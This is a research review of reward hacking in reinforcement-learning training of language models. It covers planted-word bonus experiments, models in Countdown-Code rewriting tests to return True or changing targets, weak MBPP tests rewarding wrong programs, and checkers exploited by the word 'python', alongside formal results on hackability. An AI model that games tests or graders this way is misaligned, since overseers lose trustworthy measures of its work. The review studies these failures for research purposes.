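The difficulty experiment doesn't quite support the claim that identical reward code may or may not produce hacking, because the scoring rule is itself part of the reward code. Also, all five versions reached 50% within the 100 steps, so difficulty changed when the takeover happened but didn't prevent it.

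A closer test kept the reward fixed and changed only the system message, a standing instruction placed before the prompt. Prime Intellect ran it on the 1B model and on a 3B model from the same family:

| System message | Takeover step, 1B | Takeover step, 3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | none within 100 steps |

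Telling the models to avoid metals made the exploit take over faster. Prime Intellect suggests that any mention of metals makes "silver" more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. The exploit took over in all of these runs with a bonus except the one where the 3B model had permission to optimise.

Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting and mentions no repeated runs, which makes it hard to tell which differences are real. The 1B run without a system message appears to follow the same recipe as the run that averaged all the checks, yet one took 64 steps and the other 58. If nothing else differed, that gap is due to chance, and gaps of a few steps mean little. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing, though those runs also need repeating.

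The best evidence for the dynamics view comes from a study of a more realistic loophole. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two Python files, one for the solution and one for the tests. The model could edit both, so instead of finding an expression that reaches the target number, it could change the target or rewrite the test to return True.

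Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO under this grader, and only two learned to exploit it. The rest got better at the puzzle. They then took the models that had not learned the exploit and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. This set included every solution that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. After this imitation training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

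The preparation also taught the models other things, so it doesn't by itself prove that the cheating examples were responsible. A second experiment fixed the imitation set at 2,000 solutions and varied only the share of cheating solutions. In all three models, takeover began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. Because the reward code was the same throughout, this is strong evidence that the policy's earlier training affects whether and when it uses a loophole.

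The exploits also differed. The prepared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The prepared models had hacking rates close to zero when reinforcement learning began, which is discouraging for forecasting from samples.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give this dependence on the starting policy a mathematical form. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones, and write $q$ for the share of accepted outputs that are exploits. They treat training as a smooth climb in expected reward, without sampling noise. In that idealised setting, $q$ grows exactly when

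$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

Here $H$ stands for exploits, $G$ for correct outputs and $N$ for rejected ones. Each $\bar s$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of that group fastest. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct outputs to rejected ones also shifts the policy from correct outputs towards exploits. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so it promotes exploits more strongly when they are already common. If the first term were −0.2 and the squared length 1, the share of exploits would rise if it were above 20% and fall if it were below. Both terms change as the policy changes, so the condition can hold early and fail later, or the reverse.

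Moya and colleagues simulated a simple choice problem with one verifier and three starting policies. When exploits made up half of the accepted outputs at the start, correctness fell throughout. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they made up 10%, it rose over the whole recorded run. Because all three runs used the same verifier, inspecting it could not have distinguished them.

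They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to a rule, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. They first fine-tuned it on examples of which 30% were correct and 30% were exploits. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

### What a planted word leaves out

An obvious objection to the word experiments is that the bonus is visible in the reward code. Any reviewer would notice a line that rewards the word "silver" in an essay about exercise. A reviewer who predicted that the model would start writing the rewarded word would have been right in nearly every run with a bonus. The exceptions are the 3B model with permission to optimise, and the word "Tuesday", which fell 2.3 points short of 50%. The experiments therefore show that reading the code doesn't settle when a model will start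 using an exploit, but they give little reason to doubt that it can predict which exploit the model will use.

The planted word, "silver", also differs from a natural loophole such as a lookup table. Adding the word needs no skill and is compatible with an honest answer, so it raises the reward even when the model does the task perfectly. A lookup table replaces the honest solution, so if both earn a reward of 1, the policy gains nothing by switching to the table on tasks it already solves. Whether a model uses a natural loophole of this kind should therefore depend more on task difficulty than its use of the planted word did, which if anything supports the dynamics view.

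A policy can also change more than the reward code suggests. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model seems to have moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits better. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such shift, since a forest story can easily include a copper key.

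EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is a harder test of forecasts from code. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable verifier, and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. Anyone who read the verifiers would have expected hacking, but Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests missed. Longer training might have changed the result, but EleutherAI tried many variations and never got high rates of hacking within its budget.

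In a follow-up, two models were about equally able to find loopholes but differed widely in how likely they were to use them unprompted. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits in 13 new kinds when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, and Qwen fewer than 5%.

### Do more capable models exploit more?

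Most of these experiments use small models, and how much size matters has been a question since *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agent's network and, in some tasks, its training time, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

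In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently. This raised average speed because most cars were already on the motorway, but it also raised average journey time because the stopped car never arrived.

The pattern had exceptions from the start. Only five of the nine flawed rewards lowered the true reward, and in four of those five it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the Atari game, one flawed reward encouraged the agent to survive with as few shots as possible, but larger networks flew better and also scored more real points.

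Later experiments on language models haven't shown a simple rule either. Prime Intellect's 3B model took up "silver" later than its 1B model under every system message, but only two steps later without one. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat without first being given contaminated examples, while the 7B version didn't. After both were given the examples, the 7B version cheated more. A more capable model is better at finding exploits, which makes cheating more likely, but it is also better at the honest task, which makes cheating less likely.

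The training algorithm also affects how often a model hacks its reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with two related algorithms, DAPO and RLOO, on models that handle images and text. On 2-billion-parameter models, GRPO was by far the most resistant to hacking. On 8-billion-parameter models, DAPO caught up and had the lowest hacking rate, 45.5%, while RLOO remained vulnerable. The paper attributes GRPO's resistance to its normalisation, which dilutes extreme rewards. In a group of eight, no rollout can get an advantage above 2.65, however large its reward. But the same normalisation can give a rollout with a tiny bonus that maximum advantage, as in the "silver" example, so the protection may not extend to small loopholes.

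The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found are a problem for using small trial runs to forecast reward hacking. A trial of the traffic task with a small network would have shown cars merging normally, under the same reward that led a larger network to stop them.

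## The view that an audit forecasts where wrong answers are rewarded, and little else

Zhang's view, that an audit can locate false rewards but not forecast the damage, rests on an experiment that Rajan had called for in an audit of software-repair tasks. Zhang used the weak tests that come with MBPP and planted no bugs.

### Two sets of tests for the same problems

Two copies of a model were trained with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP problems. In the *leaky arm*, a program was rewarded for passing the problem's three or so original tests. In the *hardened arm*, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, a project that generated about 105 tests for each problem, instead of the original ones. The prompts, random seeds and training settings were the same, so any consistent difference between the arms should come from the tests.

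The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialised for code. Zhang ran each arm five times for 400 steps, then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. He *preregistered* the main comparisons, fixing them and the thresholds for judging them before he had the data, which kept him from picking whichever comparison turned out best. His analysis of what caused the results was exploratory, so it deserves less weight.

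### Measuring leakiness

Zhang uses his 16 samples per problem from the untrained model to calculate the problem's *leakiness*:

$$\frac{\text{programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones}}{\text{programs that pass the original tests}}$$

Take an invented problem that asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, with these original tests:

```python
assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2
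assert second_largest([10, 4, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([8, 2]) == 2
```

A function that returns `sorted(lst)[-2]` passes all three tests, but given `[5, 5, 3]` it returns 5 instead of 3. Suppose that 12 of the 16 sampled programs pass the original tests, and that nine of those 12 mishandle repeated numbers. The extra tests include lists with repeats, so the nine fail them, and the leakiness is 9/12, or 0.75. The four programs that failed the original tests don't count because they would earn no reward. If all 16 had failed, the leakiness would be undefined.

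A careful reader of the three tests could notice that none of the lists contains a repeated value, but only sampling from this model shows how often its solutions fail to account for repeats.

### What the audit predicted

During training, Zhang tracked the same ratio in the leaky arm, as the share of rewarded rollouts that failed the extra tests. He compared the two figures using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings match exactly. Across 216 problems with at least ten rewarded rollouts each, the correlation was 0.80. It was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model. Controlling for problem difficulty barely changed the 0.80 result, so leakiness isn't just another measure of difficulty.

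The audit found some leakiness in 77 of the 250 problems. On those, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

These results are less surprising than they look, because leakiness is the false-positive share at step zero. It predicts the later share well as long as training doesn't change which mistakes the model makes. Training could have removed the old mistakes or introduced new ones, but in these runs it mostly did neither.

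The forecast is useful because repairing a few sets of tests would remove much of the false reward. Eighteen problems accounted for about half of the false positives. The ranking behind that figure appears to use counts from training, though, so a team with only the audit might have to repair more sets.

Sixteen samples are too few for some problems. Rollouts from training revealed false positives on 74 problems that the audit had rated clean. Most of these leaks must have been small, given the 2.1% average, but for each of the three models, one problem with a measured leakiness of zero had false positives in more than half of its rewarded rollouts. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these problems only one, four and one times out of 16. Even with four passes, a true leakiness of 0.6 would produce no false positives about 2.6% of the time, since $0.4^4\approx0.026$, and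 a single pass gives almost no information about leakiness.

The audit is least reliable on problems that the model can rarely solve. On these problems, a lone passing rollout gets the largest advantage, so GRPO reinforces a false positive most strongly.

### Wrong programs and faulty tests

Because the extra tests have bugs too, Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives recorded for the Qwen model against written rules. He confirmed that 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong answers. The interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because false positives cluster on a few problems.

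Most of the others failed because of the tests. One problem is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. MBPP+ takes its expected answers from a reference solution that overwrites its running maximum, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. Of the 102 extra tests for this problem, 48 require wrong answers. Another problem is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance, and one of its tests uses an empty string, which the instructions don't cover.

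As Zhang found more of these faults, his estimate of the share that was truly wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. His estimates for the other models were 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, though he audited the Llama results less thoroughly.

Faulty extra tests weaken the forecast somewhat. They reject the same correct programs before and during training, which raises the correlation without showing that the audit can locate wrong code. They also gave the hardened arm flawed rewards, so the experiment compares weak tests with better but imperfect ones.

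### More reward, little measurable harm

The leaky arm earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the hardened arm. To find out whether the leaky arm had also learned less, Zhang tested both on 292 problems neither had trained on, with extra tests for each problem. The hardened arm scored 0.20 points higher. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit he had set in advance for acceptable harm.

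Both arms improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and by about 1.6 on the others, or roughly 2 points on average. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement. The result is good evidence against serious damage in these runs, but it doesn't show that weak tests leave learning intact when there is much more to learn.

Leakiness also failed to predict where any harm would occur. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems that the audit rated leaky, the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse after training on the weak tests, the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better, and the Llama result was too uncertain to show a change in either direction. Five problems made up 60% of the Qwen gap, so even that result may not mean much.

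### Selection rather than learning

The false positives didn't become clearly more common during Qwen's training, either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model already made, rather than teaching it to exploit the tests.

In the second-largest problem, suppose that 100 rollouts from the untrained model contain 40 failures, 45 programs that pass but don't handle repeats, and 15 correct programs. After training, there might be 20 failures, 60 programs that pass but don't handle repeats, and 20 correct ones. Both kinds of passing program have become more common, but the wrong ones are still 75% of those that pass. If the model had learned to exploit the tests, that share would have grown, or new kinds of wrong program would have appeared.

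Zhang also examined the programs themselves. He took 11 problems where false positives persisted and sampled the untrained models again. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Pooling the models differently lowers that count to seven. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that he confirmed as wrong were different, so the model wasn't repeating one trick. He also searched for signs of deliberate-looking hacks and found none.

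But an exploit that already exists in the untrained model can still come to dominate during training, as "copper" did in Prime Intellect's experiments. The difference is probably that a story with the bonus word earned more than an equally good story without it, whereas a forgetful program and a correct one both earn 1.

In 12% to 14% of groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. These groups could have increased the share of false positives, but many came from problems where nearly every passing program was already wrong, so the share had little room to rise.

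Four hundred steps might have been too few, so Zhang preregistered new 800-step runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models, three per arm for each model. His criteria for growth included a rise in the share of groups whose passing programs were all wrong, and neither model met them. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the runs could reliably have detected a rise of about 3.4 points. The Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. The new runs also reused the same 250 problems and left out the Qwen model.

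Model size is a bigger gap in the evidence, since nobody has repeated the experiment with larger models or longer programs. Zhang sampled two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, but didn't train them. Of their programs that passed the original tests, 15.0% and 13.6% failed the extra ones, close to the 15.3% he found for the small Qwen model before training. Their false positives also tended to fall on the same problems. As before, some of these failing programs are probably correct, but the weak tests clearly still matter for better models. Sampling without training can't show whether a larger model would also learn to special-case the tests.

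### Random errors and persistent ones

Several studies of random errors also report that a faulty verifier does little harm. But their reasoning doesn't explain Zhang's result, because random errors affect training differently.

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the answer looks like. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

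$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, $J$ is 0.7, so correct answers still earn more. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that random errors multiply the learning signal by this factor in the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training will still improve the policy if $J$ is positive, and make it collapse if $J$ is negative.

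Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on MBPP with Qwen3 8B. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for entire groups of rollouts, chosen at random. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score on 90 validation problems stayed within one point of the score from error-free training, and with 30% reversed it stayed within about two. These differences were smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

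The reason training can survive this is simple. Reversing a group's results changes the sign of every advantage $A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A-pA=(1-2p)A$$

When 20% of rewards are reversed, training still moves in the right direction on average, with 60% of the original strength. Reversing rewards for individual rollouts seemed to do more damage than reversing them for whole groups at the same 10% rate, though Plesner and colleagues had only one or two runs for most of these comparisons.

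They drew new errors each time a problem came up, and warn that this doesn't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. In the second-largest problem, the forgetful program always earns as much as the correct one, and an index $J$ well above zero for the whole test suite can hide this.

The evidence on random errors is also less settled than the title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* suggests. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier evidence of robustness came from "noisy" datasets that contained correct answers, and that random-error models don't match the fixed rules of real verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and resolves much of this disagreement by separating random label flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Models often tolerate random flips,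 but accuracy falls steadily as the second kind of error becomes more common.

Even rule-based maths checkers make errors that cluster. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled nearly 25,000 groups of eight answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group. Eight answers therefore give about as much information about its errors as 1.7 independent ones, since $8/(1+7\times0.53)\approx1.7$. Part of the correlation may come from differences in problem difficulty, which Xin didn't separate out.

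Clustered errors are a problem for methods that correct rewards using estimated error rates, such as those in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) and *Noise-corrected GRPO*, because knowing that 15% of passing programs are wrong doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

### One trick that works on every problem

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that persistent false positives can do serious damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues used DAPO, a close relative of GRPO, to train models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker is easy to write for this task, so they could introduce one kind of checking error at a time and still measure true accuracy.

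Some of the faulty checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. These are the percentages of new problems that the models got right on a single attempt after training:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
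| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The models got 20.6% and 16.2% right before training, so the "python" fault made them far worse. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

The two words differ so much because each came with a different way of answering. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Models that learned to write "python" produced a program. They could not run it, so they made up its output, and the reward for the word reinforced the made-up answers too.

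Egashira and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*. For a word or phrase $t$, it is the average advantage that outputs containing $t$ would get from a perfect checker:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage calculated from true correctness. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong answers, with true advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the phrase occurs in one correct answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −1/3. Rewarding the phrase would favour answers that tend to be wrong.

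To test the idea, they trained OLMo3-7B many times, with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase each time. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
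| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to appear with correct answers spread, and the checker soon accepted almost everything. This left the model little to learn from and kept its accuracy lower than it could have been. Among phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers, rare ones tended to fade, while common ones led to collapse. When the checker accepted "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

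This partly contradicts the claim that an audit can't forecast harm. Measuring the frequency and the conditional advantage takes only samples of the untrained model and a trustworthy checker, both of which Zhang's audit uses, so a team that suspected a particular exploit could measure them before training. The forecast would be rough, though. The two phrases with negative values had almost the same conditional advantage and frequencies that differed only by a factor of about two, yet training collapsed with one and was nearly normal with the other.

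The error rate alone predicted training outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the tolerance around the right answer with one that covered only half the range, above or below it, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, probably because the one-sided tolerance pushed the model to guess consistently high or low. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit it. The fault had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a different starting model, because it never wrote "python" during training.

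### Why the outcomes differ

The most likely explanation for the different results is that "python" earned a reward on every problem, so all 64 problems in each training step could reinforce the same habit. A program that mishandles repeated numbers passes on the second-largest problem, but the same mistake doesn't help with balancing brackets, so mistakes like these give the model no single habit to strengthen. The 173 problems with little or no leakiness also kept rewarding almost only correct programs.

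The arithmetic models also had more to learn. Error-free training raised Qwen's accuracy by 65 points, compared with about two points in Zhang's experiment, so a fault that slows learning would be much easier to see in the arithmetic experiment. This could explain some of the difference in the milder cases, but not a fall to 0.6%.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. They class the weak MBPP tests as errors that a policy can't exploit, along with other faults that behave much like noise. But the models in Zhang's experiment triggered the error constantly on leaky problems, and a lookup table would probably pass most sets of three tests. It seems more accurate to say that these models didn't exploit the tests beyond the mistakes they already made. It is also easier to check in advance whether one trick works across many problems than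 whether a policy "can" exploit an error.

Egashira and colleagues call for similar experiments on code, where both kinds of fault occur. Weak tests mostly reward a different mistake on each problem, while a grader that treats an early exit as success rewards the same few lines on every problem. Zhang's finding of little harm is therefore no evidence that such a grader is safe.

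## What can be proved from a reward function alone

The checkers that accepted "Certainly" and "python" differed by only one word of code, but only one of them made the models almost useless. To forecast reward hacking from the code, we need to know how well such differences in outcome can be predicted from the reward function alone. Researchers have proved some results about this for settings simple enough to specify completely.

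Most of the proofs concern a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and *transitions*, which are the probabilities of reaching each next state after each action. A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token.

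### A bonus that pays for pacing

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal. The designer gives it 10 points for reaching the goal and, to help it learn, 1 point for every step towards the goal. Steps away from the goal earn nothing. The episode ends when the robot arrives or after 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

Walking straight to the goal earns 5 + 10 = 15 points. Pacing between two squares earns a point on every second step, or 50 in total. Pacing for most of the episode and then reaching the goal on step 99 takes 52 steps forward and 47 back, and earns 52 + 10 = 62 points.

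Something similar happened in a real experiment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes a 1998 account of a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A reader could find the pacing loop from the reward formula only if they also knew that the robot can step backwards. In a corridor with one-way doors, the same bonus would do no harm. The best behaviour also depends on the discount factor, even when the reward code stays the same. With no time limit and $\gamma=0.9$, pacing forever is worth 5.3 points and walking straight is worth 10.7, the most the robot can get. With $\gamma=0.99$, pacing is worth 50.3 and walking straight only 14.5.

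Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, showed how to add a bonus without this risk. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pays

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the corridor, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a step forward then earns 1 point and a step back costs 1. Around any loop, every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

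$$(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0))+(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1))+\dots+(\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_{n-1}))=0$$

A hundred steps of pacing now earn nothing, while walking straight still earns 15.

With discounting, the bonuses around a single loop can have a non-zero sum, but the guarantee still holds. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the total bonus over $T$ steps as $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and the second depends only on the starting state. In the long run, every policy therefore receives the same bonus, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

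The undiscounted guarantee assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state with a potential of zero. A time limit can violate this assumption, since a robot that runs out of time one step short of the goal keeps a 4-point bonus. If the designer treats running out of time as reaching the end state, every path gets the same 5-point bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. An added reward of any other form could make a worse policy optimal, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. A bonus of another form is therefore a reason to look for loops, but the one-way corridor shows that there may not be any.

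This check is of little use for a grader that scores only finished answers. Potential-based bonuses for the tokens of an answer add up to $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the bonus cancels out. Any bonus that can affect the update, such as Prime Intellect's bonus for "silver", must differ between answers to the same prompt, so it can't be potential-based.

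A potential-based bonus can change training even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The bonus in effect changes the learner's starting point, which matters if training stops before it finds the best policy.

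### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

For the corridor, it was enough to compare two versions of one reward. A team with a grader wants to know something harder, which is whether the grader can ever favour worse behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average reward from the imperfect stand-in, or *proxy*, that training uses. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

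$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Take a single coding task on which a policy can give an honest solution, a special-casing one or a failing one. The true reward pays 1 for the honest solution only, while the grader also pays 1 for special-casing. These two policies are enough to make the pair hackable:

| Policy | Honest | Special-casing | Failing | True reward | Grader's reward |
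|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The main theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The set of policies must contain an *open set*, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in probability. On such a set of policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value.

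A policy's average reward is a linear function of its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state. If two reward functions rank policies differently, the two average rewards increase in different directions. So if the visit counts can change slightly in every direction, some change raises one average reward and lowers the other.

The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, because that set contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that it also covers the policies within any fixed margin of the best reward, and those that nearly always take the same action in each state, so ruling out poor or very random policies doesn't avoid the theorem. It is less certain that the theorem covers neural networks, because they have too few parameters to represent every possible policy over long texts.

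The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. If the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, then for any true reward there is a proxy that is unhackable, isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies identically to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition on visit counts to correct a small gap in the original theorem. The condition rules out sets of only two policies, where a proxy that isn't constant has to rank one above the other. If the true reward also ranks one higher, the proxy either agrees completely or reverses the order.

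The coding task shows how weak a guarantee "unhackable" can be. Suppose a policy must always give the same kind of answer, so there are only three policies: honest, special-casing and failing. The true reward ranks the honest policy first and the other two equal. The grader ranks the honest and special-casing policies equal and the failing policy last. The two rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable, yet the special-casing policy earns full reward from the grader without solving the task.

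Hackability also depends on the true reward, so it can't be determined from the reward code alone. Skalse and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns 1 point for each room it cleans. If the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, this reward is unhackable over all choices of rooms. If the kitchen's true value is 3, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more points than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less.

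### Why hackability is not a forecast

Almost every imperfect reward counts as hackable, so the label doesn't separate dangerous graders from harmless ones. Even a grader that never accepts a wrong answer can be hackable. Suppose two tasks matter equally, but the grader gives 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. A policy that solves only the first task earns 2 points. A policy that solves each task 60% of the time earns only 1.8 points, even though it solves more tasks on average. This makes the grader hackable, though nobody would expect it to cause much trouble.

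The definition also ignores how training moves from one policy to another. It requires only that a bad pair exist, however unlikely training is to reach either policy. It doesn't distinguish a high-scoring bad policy from a low-scoring good one. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would count as evidence of hackability but isn't a realistic worry. They suggest that later work should weight such pairs by the probability of encountering them, and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

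*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes one based on a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a training team wants to know, but it requires knowing the reference policy as well as the true reward. It also doesn't settle whether the coding task's grader is hackable, because every mixture of honest and special-casing answers maximises that grader's reward. Some of those mixtures are better than the reference policy and others may be worse, so the result depends on which one training produces.

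*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that scoring below the best possible policy isn't necessarily harmful, and proposes comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. An agent can exploit a flaw and still leave things better than before, and a theorem that only ranks policies against each other can't be used to identify such cases.

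### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A yes-or-no definition discards the size of the disagreement. Gleave and colleagues devised a distance between reward functions, called EPIC, that requires no training. It first removes any potential-based bonus from both rewards. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between them over a chosen collection of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a distance:

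$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that it limits the *regret*, meaning the true reward lost by optimising the wrong function. The loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true reward. $K$ must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either optimal policy as in the coverage distribution.

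That condition is a serious obstacle for graders. On a single task that a grader scores once, EPIC reduces to the ordinary correlation between correctness and acceptance. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct and accepted, 490 are wrong and rejected, and 10 contain an exploit that the grader accepts. The correlation is 0.98 and the distance is only 0.1. But if training produces a policy that always uses the exploit, the exploit will be 100 times as common as in the sample, so $K$ is at least 100. The formula then allows a loss above 100. Since the largest possible loss is 1, the bound is true but uninformative about this exploit.

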